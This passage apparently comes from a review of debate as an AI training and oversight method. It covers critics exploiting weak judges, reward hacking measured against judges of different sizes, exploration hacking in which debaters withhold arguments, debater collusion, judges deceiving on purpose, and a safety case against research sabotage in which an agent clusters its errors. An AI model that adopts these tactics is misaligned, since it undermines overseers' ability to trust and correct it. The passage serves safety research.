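Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells, Velja and others (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The two findings are compatible. A critic who persuades a judge to reject correct solutions makes the judge less accurate, but the solver still learns as long as its correct solutions win more often than its wrong ones. The solver's accuracy can therefore rise while the judge's verdicts get worse. This is probably fragile, because the solver stops learning if the critic becomes good enough to win every time, as Bob did without a word limit.

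Kenton and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the difficulty of the task. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems and judge most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. In their own experiment, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising. They also used more capable models and harder problems, and trained all the weights.

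These reasons are plausible, but nobody has tested them by changing one factor at a time. The word limit may also matter, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic exploited the judge when it could write at length, even with the harder problems and stronger models.

The choice of rewards can go wrong in other versions of the game too. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a game where an estimator evaluates competing provers. They describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives, although they had designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

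### Whether the critic needs training

If the main benefit comes from having any critic at all, developers could skip training one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in 2026 without training any models. It used best-of-$N$ selection, which generates several outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. This imitates some of the pressure of training, and researchers can apply it to each debater separately.

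They collected 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and had the judge score the results. They could then calculate the effect of selecting the best of $n$ draws from a pool of $N$ outputs. An output ranked $k$ from the bottom comes out on top with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

For the best of 50 solutions, this is 2% with one draw and about 18% with ten.

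On a set of programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate, but adding a critic removed this effect. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no difference on the programs, the puzzles or formal proofs. A rebuttal helped on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs, where giving the solver more room to think helped more than debate.

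Kenton and colleagues inferred the opposite, that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice. In their preliminary runs, debates with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic, and sometimes did worse.

The disagreement may reflect how strongly each method optimises. Choosing the best of ten or twenty outputs can only find arguments a model already produces fairly often. Training can develop behaviour that was very rare at first, including ways to satisfy a fixed critic, and can make it common across all questions. Arcadia Alignment studied each question separately, so it could not observe this effect. Its debaters also had no private reasoning, its main tests covered only 28 questions, and it describes its evidence on training the critic as inconclusive. For now, the stronger evidence for an untrained critic applies to light optimisation, and training optimises much more strongly.

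### How much a better judge would help

The obvious alternative is to find a judge who is harder to fool. Wang, whose October 2026 study used very small models and no critic, gives an idea of how much this could achieve. His measure of hacking is the share of the judge's remaining good rejections that training destroys. If the judge approves a fraction $f_0$ of wrong answers at the start and $f$ later on, the measure is

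$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

In one pairing, the judge approved 26.5% of the model's wrong answers before training and 86% late in training, so $h$ was about 0.8. The model's accuracy on unseen problems fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge from the same family approved 16% of the same model's wrong answers at first and 47% by the end, so $h$ was about 0.37, and the model's accuracy stayed at 33%.

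Wang measured each judge's skill as the probability that it would score a random right answer above a random wrong one. Across twelve pairings, the rank correlation between this skill and $h$ was −0.69, so better judges were generally fooled less. Three judges of similar size from different model families had $h$ values of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85, so size alone did not determine how much a judge was fooled.

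None of the judges produced a clear gain in accuracy. When Wang instead rewarded the larger of his two models for true answers, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had kept that model from improving. The smaller model did not clearly improve even then. AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, and he says he checked the results himself. The small scale is a more serious limitation, especially since the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning.

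Kenton and colleagues suspect that debaters trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually find the judge's flaws unless something else prevents it. Wang's results fit this view but cannot establish it.

Hacking will also be harder to measure on questions without clear answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest training against a small judge and using a more powerful one in place of known correct answers. This could fail if both judges share a weakness. Wang cites work by Liu and others (2026) in which models trained against a judge that reasons before answering also scored well with a stronger judge, partly by producing adversarial outputs.

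### What training has to achieve besides a good judge

Even if a judge withstood training, that would not be enough to show that the resulting model was safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out the rest of the argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. It needs four claims:

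1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. A model that plays close to optimally gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the model is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to a disaster.

The first claim can fail even when training appears to have finished. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, both debaters might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Performance would then level off, as it does when a model has nothing left to learn.

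Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards by leaving strategies untried. One idea is to keep training Bob with Alice fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she had not been holding back. Another is to train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. They say nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.

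DeepMind's comparison of earlier and later debaters shows that Alice and Bob stopped improving under their training process. Alice could still have learned more mathematics, since the same model reached higher accuracy with true answers. A noisy judge may explain the plateau better than a model that deliberately held back, but the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

If the judge has exploitable weaknesses, a model that explores more thoroughly will find more of them. The first claim therefore helps only if the second is also true.

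The second claim depends on good human input, which in the sketch comes from a model that imitates human judgement. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that people's systematic errors are small and that the imitation adds few errors. Developers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may make different mistakes in other subjects. The judge model might also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps to help the model being trained. In the sketch, developers would test whether the judge is capable of such deception, but this may not work once judges become more capable.

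Good input may also not be enough if the form of the argument is wrong. Some of what an expert knows cannot be argued step by step. A debater might also shift the meaning of a word between subclaims, as with "the iceberg" in the OpenAI debates, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. The sketch uses prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, but that protocol does not prevent such shifts in meaning.

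DeepMind's experiment offers little evidence for the second claim, because its critic had no incentive to be honest when Alice was right. Kenton and colleagues also start from models that are not already colluding. They warn that two misaligned debaters could easily work together to fool the judge, so debate training has to begin before a model has goals that would make collusion attractive.

### Where single errors are tolerable

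For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to train the model while it is in use. The debaters would argue about every answer and action, and developers would regularly retrain the model on the verdicts. If new kinds of questions made the model less honest, the retraining would push it back toward honesty.

The model would make some errors before each correction, so the scheme needs what Paul Christiano calls a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can't do much damage. If one bad decision does at most $\rho$ damage and the model makes $k$ decisions between updates, then $\rho k$ has to be small compared with everything at stake.

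The sketch tries to create such a setting by confining the agent to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works there for about twelve hours and produces a research paper, and then developers reset the data centre. Before anyone uses the paper, another version of the model checks it in several debates, and the paper has to pass them all.

For the fourth claim, developers would estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage requires and show that the agent is unlikely to take that many. Suppose a session has 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, so the average session has ten errors. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and errors are independent, it will almost never succeed. But a guarantee about the average does not make errors independent. A model could average ten errors per session by making none in four sessions out of five and 50 in the fifth. Resetting the data centre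 makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across sessions, but it does not stop errors from clustering within one.

Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. It also does not apply where a single error could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late. In those settings, they suggest having the model propose many candidate actions and holding debates about them before it acts. They are far from confident that this would work.
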